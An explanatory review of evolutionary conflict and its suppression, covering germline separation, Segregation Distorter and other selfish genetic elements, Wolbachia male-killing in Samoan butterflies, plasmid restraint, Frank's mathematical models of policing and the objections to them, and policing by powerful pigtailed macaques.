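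The result for animals is weak evidence about causes. In this sample, early separation seems to have evolved only once among animals and once among green algae, and the algae show no matching increase in cell types. Some other feature unique to animals could be responsible for the increase. Early separation could also lead to more cell types without reducing conflict, because cells that no longer need to be able to form a whole new body may be freer to specialise.

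#### Mutations and mitochondria

One rival explanation is that the germline protects genes from damage. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos describe the "dirty work" hypothesis, in which somatic cells do the tasks that cause mutations and germ cells avoid them. Plants fit this idea, since they lack an early germline and have higher mutation rates per generation. Human sperm do not fit it well. According to Radzvilavicius and colleagues, the cells that produce sperm have divided about 30 times by puberty and about 400 times by age 30, and they pass on many new mutations. If the germline exists to protect genes, it seems to do so mainly in eggs.

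Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose that the explanation is mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and offspring usually inherit them only from the mother. In their model, copying adds mutations at each cell division, but the mitochondria also separate at random into the two daughter cells, so one daughter may receive fewer faulty ones than the other. Eggs that form after many divisions are worse on average but more varied, and a few are nearly free of faults. Selection among the offspring can then favour those from these few eggs.

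An early germline limits the number of cell divisions, so it does better when copying errors are common. When errors are rare, the extra variation from more divisions outweighs the damage, and late egg formation does better. The known rates fit this pattern. Mitochondrial DNA changes 10 to 50 times faster than nuclear DNA in mammals, but at least 10 times slower in plants, sponges and corals. Tube anemones are relatives of corals, but their mitochondrial DNA evolves quickly and their larvae already have gonads, which suggests an early germline.

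This explains the distribution of germlines better than conflict does, although it is far from settled. The researchers chose unrealistically high mutation rates to make the calculations manageable, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It also treats competition among mitochondria within a cell only as a change in the mutation rate. Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane used realistic rates from mice and humans and found that selection among the mitochondria themselves was important (*The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline*, 2021).

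#### What probably came first

Conflict is also unlikely to have started the separation of germline and soma, because the first animals probably had few cells. Bourke notes that clonal cells have no potential conflict at the origin of a multicellular body, and that potential conflict appears later, as larger bodies accumulate mutations. Division of labour could have separated the soma from the germline before then. In the green algae related to *Volvox*, a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time for long. A colony can do both if some cells swim while others reproduce, which is an advantage even if no cell cheats. Howe and colleagues suggest that selection against conflict may have moved the separation earlier in development only after such a division existed.

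Selfish mutants might have contributed to the origin of the germline in a different way from the one Buss described. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses experiments in which microbial mutants that exploited a simple group also founded new groups, so the cheating lineage acted as a primitive germline. The experiments show that this can happen under suitable conditions, but not that animals began this way. Whatever its origin, an early germline blocks the inheritance of later somatic mutations, as the nematode and sea urchin experiments show.

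### How parts lose the ability to live alone

Parts also tend to lose abilities as the larger unit evolves. Michod measures this by how well a cell would survive and reproduce if it left the group. As cells specialise, that figure falls towards zero, even while the body as a whole does better. A somatic cell cannot found a new body, and a germ cell cannot survive long without the soma, so neither gains anything by leaving the group.

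The pattern appears at other levels too. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point to mitochondria, which now depend on genes in the cell's nucleus, and to social insects whose specialised castes have smaller brains. They argue that control is part of the reason, because simpler parts, though perhaps less useful, are easier to control and less likely to threaten the whole. Specialisation could have the same result without any pressure for control, since selection does not maintain abilities that a part no longer uses. The examples do not distinguish between these causes.

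For either reason, a body or colony comes to rely partly on what its members cannot do. Howe and colleagues argue that ant colonies could later tolerate queens with several mates, despite the greater potential conflict, because by then a sterile worker could not leave and found a colony of her own. The loss is not always permanent, since the few transmissible cancers have regained the ability to live as independent lineages.

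## How do genomes suppress selfish genes?

An early germline keeps mutations in skin or muscle cells out of the offspring, but it does not protect against a selfish gene that is already in the germline. Such a gene can gain by getting into more than its fair share of the eggs or sperm. Meiosis, the pair of cell divisions that produces eggs and sperm, normally prevents this.

### Fair meiosis and a gene that breaks it

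Each egg or sperm receives one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random, a rule called Mendel's law of segregation (Zanders 2022, *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?*). When the rule holds, a gene cannot spread at the expense of the other copy in the same body. Apart from chance, it spreads only if its carriers leave more offspring, which also benefits their other genes.

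The best-studied exception in flies is Segregation Distorter (SD), a group of neighbouring genes on chromosome 2 of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Biologists first described it in 1959, according to *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination*. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* lists three main parts. The driver is a shortened extra copy of the gene for RanGAP, a protein that helps move molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. A neighbouring gene strengthens the driver's effect. The third part is a short version of Responder, a stretch of repeated DNA that is much longer on most ordinary chromosomes.

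A male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome starts by making equal numbers of both kinds of sperm cell. A maturing sperm cell has to replace the proteins its DNA is wound around, so that the DNA packs tightly into the sperm head. When the driver is present, this step fails in cells with a long Responder, and they never become working sperm. Cells with the SD chromosome have the short version, so they survive and fertilise nearly all the eggs. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, found that when nothing suppressed an SD chromosome from Wisconsin, it went to all of a male's offspring instead of the expected half. It is still unclear how the altered protein affects only cells with a long Responder, but Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation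 Distorter*, link the killing to RNA molecules that the cell makes from Responder.

The driver has to stay together with the short Responder, because a driver joined to a long Responder would destroy the sperm that carried it. The two could be separated during meiosis, when paired chromosomes swap segments in a process called recombination. SD chromosomes often have inversions, reversed stretches of DNA that prevent such swaps. The mouse *t* haplotype has the same protection. The biologist Robert Trivers describes how it acquired four inversions over roughly three million years, along with a gene that makes it resistant to its own drivers. But harmful mutations accumulate on a chromosome that does not recombine.

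### The parliament of genes

SD occurs in most fruit fly populations, but always on fewer than 10 per cent of the chromosomes that could carry it. This is surprisingly rare for something that a male can pass to all of his offspring.

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a general explanation for such cases, which he called the "parliament of genes". A driver that harms the body also harms the genes on other chromosomes, which get none of its advantage, so any mutation in those genes that suppresses the driver can spread. Because these genes far outnumber the driver, one of them is likely to produce a suppressor eventually.

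Stopping drive does not change the share of surviving sperm that carry a gene on another chromosome, because half of the sperm that die carry that gene and so do half of the survivors. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) explains that the gene benefits in the next generation instead. Under drive, most surviving sperm carry the driver, so the other genes in them end up in offspring that suffer its harmful effects. A suppressor saves the sperm without the driver, so more of the suppressor's copies end up in healthier offspring.

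In Veller's model, a parent with one copy of the driver passes it to a fraction $(1+\delta)/2$ of its eggs or sperm, so $\delta$ measures the strength of drive. Individuals with two copies lose a fraction $s$ of their fitness. The driver settles at a frequency $p = \delta/s$. When drive and selection are weak, a suppressor on another chromosome has an advantage per generation of about

$$2p^2(1-p)\,\delta s$$

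If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $s$ is 0.1, then $p$ is 0.5 and the advantage is only 0.125 per cent. A suppressor that lowers its carriers' fitness by more than this cannot spread. A suppressor that arises right beside the driver's position, on a chromosome without the driver, has an advantage of 2.5 per cent because it almost never ends up on a chromosome with the driver.

Veller therefore asked whether the few genes near a driver might suppress it more often than the many on other chromosomes. If suppression has no cost, all chromosomes are the same size and there is no recombination, suppressors usually come from other chromosomes only when the number of chromosomes exceeds $1 + 1/(2\delta)$. In the example above, this threshold is 11. With the strongest possible drive in one sex, $\delta$ averages 0.5 across the sexes and the threshold falls to two. Leigh's majority, the genes on other chromosomes,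 is therefore most likely to supply the suppressor when drive is strong.

SD drives strongly and fruit flies have four pairs of chromosomes, so most of its suppressors should be on other chromosomes. Chang and colleagues tested 90 inbred strains from North Carolina by crossing them with flies that carried SD. Only two strains seemed to have a Responder short enough to escape. Of the other 88 strains, 74 reduced SD's transmission to below 90 per cent, the researchers' threshold for suppression, although the paper's abstract gives a lower count of 52. More than half of the strains had a suppressor on the X chromosome, and an estimated quarter of third chromosomes carried one. Chromosome 2, which carries SD, also had many suppressors, though the crosses could not always distinguish these from a less sensitive Responder.

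Males with SD and one of the X-linked suppressors averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with SD alone, apparently because more of their sperm survived. This supports the idea that suppressors spread by counteracting SD. However, suppressors are also common in Texas, where SD is absent, so some may have arisen or persisted for other reasons. SD's own harmful effects probably also help keep it rare.

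### When do suppressors spread?

Some selfish genes spread by changing a trait of the organism that carries them, such as the proportion of daughters among its offspring. Scott and West (2019) modelled these "trait distorters" in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. Their model excludes transposable elements and drivers such as SD, which spread by killing rival sperm, so its results apply to those only by analogy.

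Let $k$ now be the amount by which the distorter changes the trait. A parent with one copy passes it to a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of its offspring, but the distortion reduces the number of offspring by a fraction $c_{trait}$. The distorter spreads if the offspring it gains outnumber those it loses:

$$t(1-c_{trait}) > c_{trait}$$

A suppressor on another chromosome also has a cost, $c_{sup}$, for example from the energy it uses. It spreads if

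$$c_{sup} < c_{trait}$$

In one of Scott and West's examples, $t$ equals $k$, $c_{trait}$ is $k/2$ and $c_{sup}$ is 0.1, so suppressors spread only when $k$ exceeds 0.2. A weak distorter with a $k$ of 0.1 gets into 55 per cent of a carrier's offspring and reduces their number by 5 per cent. Suppressing it would reduce their number by 10 per cent, so suppressors don't spread and the distorter takes over the whole population. A distorter with a $k$ of 0.6 gets into 80 per cent of the offspring but reduces their number by 30 per cent. Suppressors then spread, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

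Weak distorters may not stay weak, because a mutant that distorts the trait slightly more can often replace the original. In this example, selection favours stronger distorters up to $k = 1$, far above the level at which suppressors start to spread. Distorters therefore tend to evolve towards a strength at which suppression removes them. Scott and West found the same pattern in separate models of a sex-ratio driver, a gene active only when it comes from the mother, and a gene that bacteria can pass to one another.

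In real organisms, suppressors may reduce fitness by much less than 10 per cent. A suppressor called *Nmy* in the fly *Drosophila simulans* destroys the RNA copies of a sex-ratio distorter before the cell can use them to make protein, which probably does the fly very little harm. Crosses between *Drosophila* species support the broader argument. The hybrids sometimes have strongly skewed sex ratios, because crossing separates distorters from the suppressors that had hidden their effects.

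### Silencing transposable elements

Destroying RNA is also one of the main defences against transposable elements. These elements can insert new copies almost anywhere in the genome, so a suppressor tied to one location would be of little use. But the cell has to make RNA from an element before the element can copy itself.

Animal germ cells contain short RNA molecules called piRNAs, many of which match the sequences of transposable elements. Each piRNA attaches to a protein and guides it to RNA from the matching element. The protein cuts up that RNA, or helps pack the element's DNA so tightly that the cell stops making RNA from it. Many piRNAs come from regions of the genome full of broken remains of old elements. If a new element inserts a copy into one of these regions, the cell starts making piRNAs against it. An element that copies itself more often is therefore more likely to trigger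 its own silencing.

This defence takes time to develop. An element called P entered *D. melanogaster* from another species and spread through wild populations in the twentieth century, after biologists had collected many laboratory strains. When wild males with the element mate with laboratory females without it, the element can copy itself freely in the offspring's germ cells, and many of the offspring are sterile. The reverse cross usually produces fertile offspring, because the wild mother's eggs contain piRNAs against the element.

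### One-parent inheritance and its side effect

A mitochondrial variant that multiplies faster inside cells can spread even if it supplies less energy. If both parents passed on mitochondria, mating would carry such a variant into new families, where it could outcompete mitochondria that supply more energy. Inheritance from the mother alone confines it to the female line in which it arose. Everyone in that line has the poorer mitochondria, so selection acts against the whole line. Maternal inheritance is thus a form of prevention, like the single-cell bottleneck at the start of a body.

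Inheriting mitochondria only from the mother also creates a new conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes, because males don't pass on their mitochondria. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which leaves more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes pass through both pollen and seeds, and some of them restore pollen production.

Many insects carry bacteria that also pass only from mother to offspring, and some of these bacteria kill males. Males can't pass the bacteria on, so killing them doesn't reduce transmission, and their infected sisters may benefit by eating the dead male eggs or facing less competition, as Hornett, Kageyama and Hurst (2022) explain in *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts*. The mother loses about half of her offspring.

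### An arms race in Samoan butterflies

The blue moon butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, carries a male-killing strain of the bacterium *Wolbachia*. In Samoa in 2001, 99 per cent of females were infected, and females outnumbered males by about 100 to 1. By 2006 the sexes were roughly equal in number, because the butterflies had acquired a gene that lets infected males survive. Sylvain Charlat and colleagues recorded part of the change on the island of Savaii, where males rose from 1 to 39 per cent of the population between 2005 and 2006. This took no more than ten generations, according to Scientific American's *But Madame Butterfly, Where Are All the Males?*.

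The gene could spread so fast because males were so rare. Every butterfly has one father and one mother, so when there are 100 females per male, the average male has 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that keeps sons alive therefore has an enormous advantage, which shrinks as males become common. In the model in *The Evolution of Sex Ratio Distorter Suppression* (Hornett, Moran and colleagues, 2014), one male arrives with two copies of the suppressor. Nearly all surviving males in the next generation have one copy, and the suppressor exceeds 95 per cent frequency within 10 to 15 generations.

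The suppressor probably arrived with an immigrant, since the 2006 butterflies had genetic variants near it that were missing from the 2001 sample. Its rapid spread carried along a large part of the surrounding chromosome. Some of the new variants had declined or disappeared by 2010. Hornett and colleagues suggest that selection was removing harmful genes that had spread with the suppressor.

*Wolbachia* persisted after the suppressor spread, and all the butterflies sampled were infected. When infected males mate with uninfected females, the embryos die, which gives infected females an advantage. The bacterium can also still kill males. Male-killing returned in Southeast Asian butterflies when researchers bred out the suppressor by crossing them with butterflies that lacked it.

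The skewed sex ratio had lasted in Samoa for more than a century before this. Estimates of the delay range from about 400 generations, in a 2022 review by Hornett and colleagues, to about 1,000, in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues, 2019). By comparison, insects have evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT within ten years, under weaker selection. Reynolds and colleagues checked all 31 chromosomes and found that males needed only one region, on chromosome 25, to survive. They had suspected that survival might need mutations on several chromosomes at once. Either the necessary mutation is extremely rare, or survival requires several changes within that region.

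Another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, does not seem to have suppressed the bacteria. Researchers recorded 20 females per male in the 1920s and found similar ratios in 1970 and 2000. Among green lacewings near Tokyo, a 2011 sample contained 57 females and 7 males, but the sexes were equally common within a few years. Four infected mothers in the 2011 sample were already producing sons, so a suppressor was probably present by then.

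### Policing and obedience in plasmids

The butterfly's suppressor works even though the bacterium keeps its ability to kill. Other controls work only if their targets respond to them. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) models this in plasmids, small and usually circular pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. A plasmid can carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, but too many copies slow the cell's growth, and too few make it likely that a daughter cell will receive none.

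Plasmids limit their numbers by producing an inhibitor that spreads through the cell and slows each plasmid's copying by binding to a target on it. More plasmids produce more inhibitor, so copying slows as numbers rise. In the model, each plasmid has a basic copying rate, a level of "policing" (how much inhibitor it makes) and a level of "obedience" (how strongly the inhibitor binds to it). If a plasmid's obedience is zero, no amount of inhibitor slows its copying.

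A plasmid could gain within its cell by making plenty of inhibitor but barely responding to it, because the others would slow down while it kept copying. Even so, inhibitor production and response both evolved in simulations that started with plasmids that had neither. Cells whose plasmids responded weakly had unstable plasmid numbers and grew more slowly, so cells with better-controlled plasmids replaced them. When the researchers increased the penalty for making the inhibitor, plasmids made less of it but responded slightly more strongly. Plasmids that ignored the inhibitor also lost every direct competition with controlled plasmids.

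These results depend on plasmids staying in one line of cells, so the plasmids in each cell were close relatives, and any that multiplied too fast suffered along with their host. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues expect control to be less precise among the many real plasmids that can move between bacteria.

### What successful suppression requires

Suppression is most likely to succeed when many genes could produce a suppressor, the driver does enough harm for suppression to be worth its cost, and suppressors arise about as quickly as drivers. Scott and West estimated how much distortion remains when new distorters and suppressors keep appearing. Let $\theta$ be the share of genes that would gain from a particular distortion, $\rho_D$ the rate at which each of them produces a distorter, and $\rho_S$ the rate at which each of the other genes produces a suppressor. If suppression is worth its cost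 and active distorters rarely overlap, the long-term average distortion is about

$$\frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

By one estimate, about 4 per cent of the genes in a woman's cells would gain from a surplus of daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion of the sex ratio is about 4 per cent of its full strength. If suppressors arise ten times less often per gene, the average rises to 42 per cent. A larger genome or a higher overall mutation rate makes no difference, because it increases distorters and suppressors in the same proportion.

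Some genes that would benefit from suppressing a selfish element can't do so. Changes to many genes can weaken SD, which may be why fruit flies have so many suppressors. In *Hypolimnas*, nearly every gene in the nucleus would benefit from keeping males alive, but the only known suppressor lies in one small part of chromosome 25. Extreme sex ratios have persisted in Tahiti since 1930, and the butterflies there still had no suppressor when Reynolds and colleagues wrote in 2019.

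## How do differences in strength change who polices?

Honeybee workers police other workers of the same size and strength. In many other groups, some members have more energy, food or allies they can use to control the rest. The biologist Steven Frank built the first formal model of how policing and competition evolve together, initially for equal members and then for unequal ones. In the unequal version, a small difference in strength can be enough for the strong to do all the policing.

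### Competition and restraint among equals

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that restraint among relatives was not enough to build complex groups and that members also had to police one another. The model starts with a group that shares a resource, such as pasture. Individual $j$ in group $i$ competes for it with intensity $z_{ij}$, the group's average intensity is $z_i$, and the individual's fitness is

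$$w_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\,(1 - z_i)$$

The fraction is the individual's share of the resource, which grows if the individual competes harder than its neighbours. The bracket is the productivity of the whole group, which falls as its members compete harder, much like a pasture ruined by overgrazing.

Suppose everyone competes at the same level $z$ and one individual raises its level slightly. The group average rises by $r$ times as much, by the definition of relatedness in models of groups. At equilibrium, the gain from a larger share exactly balances the loss from lower productivity:

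$$\frac{(1-r)(1-z)}{z} = r$$

The solution is $z^* = 1 - r$. Fitness is then $1 - z^*$, which equals $r$. Members of a clone do not compete and have a fitness of 1, the highest possible. In a group of 20 strangers, $r$ is 0.05 rather than zero, because each individual makes up a twentieth of its own group. The strangers compete at a level of 0.95 and destroy 95 per cent of what the group could have produced.

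### When does a policer gain?

The model then adds a second trait, $a$, which is the effort an individual puts into policing. Each unit of effort costs the individual $c$. If the group's average effort is $a_i$, that fraction of the resource is divided fairly and members compete only for the rest:

$$w_{ij} = \left[a_i - c\,a_{ij} + (1-a_i)\frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\right]\left[1-(1-a_i)\,z_i\right]$$

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, worked out when policing can start in a population that has none. A rare mutant invests an amount $\delta$. Its relatives tend to share the mutation, so the average effort in its group is $r\delta$. Everyone competes at $1-r$, and the mutant's fitness is

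$$w_\delta = (1-c\delta)\left[1-(1-r\delta)(1-r)\right]$$

Policing spreads if this is greater than $r$, the fitness of everyone else. When $\delta$ is small, the condition simplifies to

$$r < 1 - c$$

Policing therefore starts more easily among distant relatives than among close ones. The table shows what happens to a mutant that polices fully ($\delta = 1$) when $c$ is 0.1.

| Relatedness $r$ | Fitness with no policing | Productivity of the policer's group | Policer's fitness |
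|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.898 |

When $r$ is 0.05, the group is so unproductive that a little policing nearly doubles its productivity, and the policer gains much more than the tenth of its share that it gives up. When $r$ is 0.95, the members already restrain themselves. Policing can add only 5 per cent to the group's productivity, so a policer that gives up 10 per cent of its share does worse than if it had not policed.

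Among the 20 strangers, the policer's neighbours do even better than the policer. They give up nothing for policing and have the full 0.098, while the policer has 0.088. Policing spreads only because groups with a policer outproduce groups without one.

Frank (2003) points out in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that egg-eating by honeybee workers need not make the colony more productive. In the pasture model, by contrast, the policer gains only through the group's higher productivity.

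### Hidden competitiveness

Once policing has started, selection in this simple model keeps increasing it until it is nearly complete. With $r$ at 0.05 and $c$ at 0.1, average fitness rises from 0.05 to about 0.9. But the members do not become more restrained. As policing approaches completeness, their competitiveness rises towards

$$\frac{1-r}{r(1-c)}$$

In this example, competitiveness is about 21, compared with 0.95 before policing began. Policing suppresses almost all of its effect. Frank suggests thinking of most of this competitiveness as effort spent evading the police.

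In the same fitness equation, if policing stays at 90 per cent, selection raises competitiveness to about 6.8. The tenth that escapes control then does 0.68 units of damage, only modestly less than the 0.95 in a group without policing. At 99 per cent, the damage is about 0.17. Policing must therefore be close to perfect to achieve most of its benefit. Deterring egg-laying in wasps also requires near-perfect policing, though for a different reason.

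A group in this condition is also fragile. Frank compares it to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts the fish at the surface. If competitiveness were 21 and policing lapsed by about 5 per cent, the uncontrolled competitiveness would reduce the group's productivity to zero. Restraint would eventually evolve again, but only after the group had been damaged.

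Male-killing returned in blue moon butterflies that had lost their suppressor, which shows that a harmful ability can survive under suppression. The model predicts that the ability also grows stronger under suppression, but the butterfly result does not show this.

The extreme figure of 21 depends on competition being free for the competitor. Frank recognised that this was unrealistic and added a cost $d$ for each unit of competitiveness:

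$$w_{ij} = (1 - c\,a_{ij} - d\,z_{ij})\left[a_i + (1-a_i)\frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\right]\left[1-(1-a_i)\,z_i\right]$$

More policing can still provoke more competition when policing is weak. Once policing is strong, most of an individual's effort to compete is wasted, but the fitness penalty $d$ still applies to all of it, so competitiveness declines. Both traits often settle at intermediate values. If $r$ is 0.05 and the penalties for policing and competing are both 0.1, policing settles at about 0.75 and competitiveness at about 1.6. Average fitness is then about 0.47, which is far above 0.05 but only half of what the model predicts without a penalty for competing.

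The comparison of bees and wasps suggests that this disadvantage matters, because fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective, whereas free competition would have led more of them to reproduce.

### A small advantage in resources

Frank represented differences in strength by replacing the 1 at the start of the last equation with $k_{ij}$, the resources an individual has to spend. The average is 1, and individual $j$'s resources differ from it by $\alpha_j$. Each individual can adjust its policing and competitiveness to its resources.

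A numerical analysis gave a simple result. Everyone competes equally hard, whatever their resources, and the differences appear only in policing:

$$a_j = a^* + \frac{\alpha_j}{c}$$

Here $a^*$ is the level at which everyone would police if they were equal, and $c$ is the cost per unit of policing. When $c$ is 0.1, dividing by $c$ multiplies any difference in resources by ten. Suppose $a^*$ is 0.75, half the group has resources 7.5 per cent above average, and the other half has resources 7.5 per cent below. The strong then police at 1.5, twice the average, and the weak at 0. If $c$ were 0.5, the same difference in resources would move each half's policing only 0.15 away from $a^*$.

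An extra unit of policing brings the same benefit to every member of the group, whoever supplies it, but it takes a smaller share of a rich member's remaining resources than of a poor member's. A rich member therefore keeps adding effort until it has used its whole advantage on policing and has no more left than anyone else. All members then have the same fitness.

This result depends on two assumptions. First, the model assumes that strength comes from chance differences in the environment, such as a good feeding site, and is not inherited. If it were inherited, strong lineages might multiply and change the make-up of the group, which the model does not account for. Second, the formula holds only while differences in strength are small enough that nobody's policing would have to fall below zero. For larger differences, Frank conjectured, without a formal proof, that individuals below some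 cut-off in strength would not police at all, and that those above it would police more the stronger they were.

The model also defines strength narrowly, as having more to spend. Each unit a strong member spends on policing or competing works no better than a weak member's. Frank's 2003 review gives further reasons why the strong might take over policing: they can control weaker members more easily, and they have more to gain if they account for most of the group's reproduction. The equations leave out the possibility that an individual with that much control could also cheat without punishment.

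The review also considers the very unequal relationship between a host and the microbes inside it. Microbes may compete to reach the places from which they can pass to new hosts, and their movements can disrupt the host's development. A host that blocks these movements benefits at once. It could instead make transmission random, so that microbes gained nothing by competing and eventually evolved to stop. But that host may die long before its microbes evolve any restraint, so random transmission spreads only if groups of related hosts share microbes over many generations and compete with other groups. Even an overwhelmingly strong enforcer may therefore not evolve a control that would benefit everyone in the long run.

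### Objections to the model

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, changed several of Frank's assumptions and concluded that policing may evolve less easily than his results suggest. Their first objection is that a policer in Frank's model gives up a fraction of its share, so it loses very little when selfishness has left the group with almost nothing to share. In the example with 20 strangers, the policer gives up a tenth of 0.098, or less than 0.01. When El Mouden and colleagues removed this effect, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

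A simplified calculation shows why. If the policer pays a fixed amount $c\delta$ however badly the group is doing, its fitness is

$$r + r(1-r)\,\delta - c\,\delta$$

and policing spreads when $r(1-r)$ exceeds $c$. With $c$ at 0.1, $r$ has to lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Close relatives still have too little conflict for policing to be worthwhile, but now strangers in large groups do not police either, because each receives too small a part of the benefit. Policing could start among eight strangers but not among nine.

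Frank also assumes that policing restores all the productivity that selfishness would have destroyed. El Mouden and colleagues found that complete policing does not evolve without that assumption. They also found that large groups and competition between relatives work against policing, and that policing is easier for a population to maintain than to acquire. A group that loses its police may therefore not regain them under the same conditions that had sustained policing.

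Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, questioned the idea that low relatedness itself favours policing. They followed individual genes in families of full siblings ($r$ = 0.5) and half-siblings ($r$ = 0.25). In their model, a small amount of policing spreads from zero when

$$\frac{r\,z}{1-z} > c$$

If competitiveness $z$ is fixed, the left side is twice as large for full siblings as for half-siblings, so higher relatedness helps policing to spread. But if competitiveness has had time to reach $1-r$, the left side becomes $1-r$, which gives Frank's condition again. Distant relatives compete more, and the extra damage makes policing worthwhile despite their low relatedness. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by kin selection, like other forms of helping, and is not an alternative to it.

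They agree with Frank about where evolution eventually leads but doubt that many species get there. Populations can settle into stable mixtures of police and "civilians", who benefit from policing without contributing to it. New mutations can move a population out of such a mixture, but only if they arise in a suitable order. The number of generations this takes is roughly one over the square of the mutation rate, or about a trillion if the rate is one in a million. So when only some members of a group police, they may still all be equally strong.

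Kümmerli looked for the predicted link between policing and relatedness in the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which have separate police forces but share a criminal code. Data on relatedness were not available, so the study used an index of similarity based on the number of citizens and the proportion of foreigners. In 2009, cantons with lower similarity spent more per person on policing (correlation −0.54). They also had more crime after allowing for police spending. This is weak support for the model, because the index partly measures population size, and populous urban cantons may need more police for reasons unrelated to kinship.

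None of these objections concerns the prediction that the strong will do most of the policing, and a fixed cost could even make strength more important. Among 20 strangers, policing would start only if it cost less than 0.0475 per unit, under half the figure in the example. Having 7.5 per cent more resources would not lower an individual's policing cost that much, but having neighbours that did not dare to attack it might.

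### Which macaques stop fights?

Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, measured which animals police, and how much they risk by doing so, in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in Georgia. A macaque polices by intervening in a fight without taking sides. It may approach the fighters, stand between them or threaten both at once. This is riskier than the policing done by insect workers that eat other workers' eggs, because either fighter may attack the macaque that intervenes.

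The researchers recorded 1,111 conflicts in 156 hours of observation. The group's 48 adults and near-adults made 447 policing interventions and took a side in another 1,135 interventions. Policing counted as successful if the fighting stopped or became less intense within five seconds, which happened 189 times. Four animals, the highest-ranking female and three of the four adult males, averaged 34.5 successes each, for a total of 138, or 73 per cent of all successes.

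The researchers measured power by a signal in which a macaque draws back its lips and shows its teeth. In any pair, the same animal almost always gives this signal, and it is usually the one that gives way in a fight. A macaque scored higher if it received more signals and if they came more evenly from the whole group. The score therefore reflects agreement among the others that the animal could defeat them, and not just the animal's size. Most scores were low and a few were very high. The average was 81, and the top male's was about 1,100.

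Power accounted for nearly half of the variation in how often animals policed, whereas the number of relatives they had in the group explained little. Kinship is also unlikely to have motivated the four main police, since 98.5 per cent of their policing interventions were in fights between animals unrelated to them. More powerful animals also received less aggression in return. Across the whole group, policing provoked 37 aggressive responses, about one for every 12 interventions, compared with one for every seven when the intervener took a side.

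These results fit Frank's prediction that policing falls to those for whom it is least burdensome, but for a different reason. In the model, policing takes as much from a strong individual as from a weak one, but the strong one has more to spare. Among the macaques, policing is less of a burden for powerful animals because others recognise their power and rarely fight back when they step in. Flack and colleagues therefore argue that individual vigour is not enough and that the others must also agree on who is powerful. Power predicted the success and burden of policing very well among the 12 animals with above-average scores, though the top male alone had a large influence on the fitted lines. It predicted little about either among the 33 animals with below-average scores.

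### How much inequality does policing need?

Flack and colleagues suspected that this kind of policing works only in very unequal groups, and they explored the idea with a simple model that draws two animals at random from a distribution of power. The more unequal the two are, the less likely they are to fight, but the more harm a fight does. A third animal, more powerful than 99 per cent of the group, may intervene. The more its power exceeds the stronger fighter's, the more likely it is to succeed.

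As inequality increases from a low level, the expected harm from fighting first rises and then falls. With moderate inequality, damaging fights are still common and the would-be enforcer is not powerful enough to stop them reliably. With great inequality, the weak seldom challenge the strong and the enforcer nearly always succeeds. The fall is steepest when a few animals are far more powerful than the rest, as in the real group. A society that gradually becomes more unequal might therefore have to go through a worse period before policing by the powerful begins to work.

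This result depends heavily on how the model defines harm. Fights between equals do no damage in the model, so an equal society is peaceful by assumption. The researchers also say that the model does not explain how policing first arises.

Comparisons with other macaques give the idea some support. In rhesus and long-tailed macaques, power seems to be more evenly spread, and high-ranking animals that intervene reportedly often make fights worse. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, suggests that policing by a powerful few may stabilise only societies where power is similarly skewed. However, after studying seven captive groups of rhesus macaques, Beisner and McCowan (2013) proposed in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* that some interventions that take sides, such as supporting an unrelated subordinate, also help to keep the peace. If so, counting only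 impartial interventions misses part of the policing in less unequal species.

### Removing the police

To test whether the group depends on powerful animals to stop fights, the same researchers removed the three males among the four main police and compared 78 hours without them with the 156 ordinary hours. On randomly chosen days, about once a fortnight, they confined the males indoors for ten hours. The males could still see and hear the others but had very little physical contact with them. The researchers left the top female in the group because removing her might have upset the ranking of the other females.

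Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) report in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* that the remaining animals joined one another's fights more often and more violently. Friendly contact and reconciliation after fights declined. Direct attacks by one animal on another also became more frequent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The effects extended to animals that were not fighting. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, mapped who groomed, played with and sat near whom. Taking out three males would shrink such a network even if no other animal changed its behaviour, so the researchers deleted the males from the data for ordinary days and compared the resulting network with the one from days when the males were really absent. On those days, the remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners,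 and in both activities they kept more to partners about as well connected as themselves. The number of animals each one sat in contact with did not change significantly.

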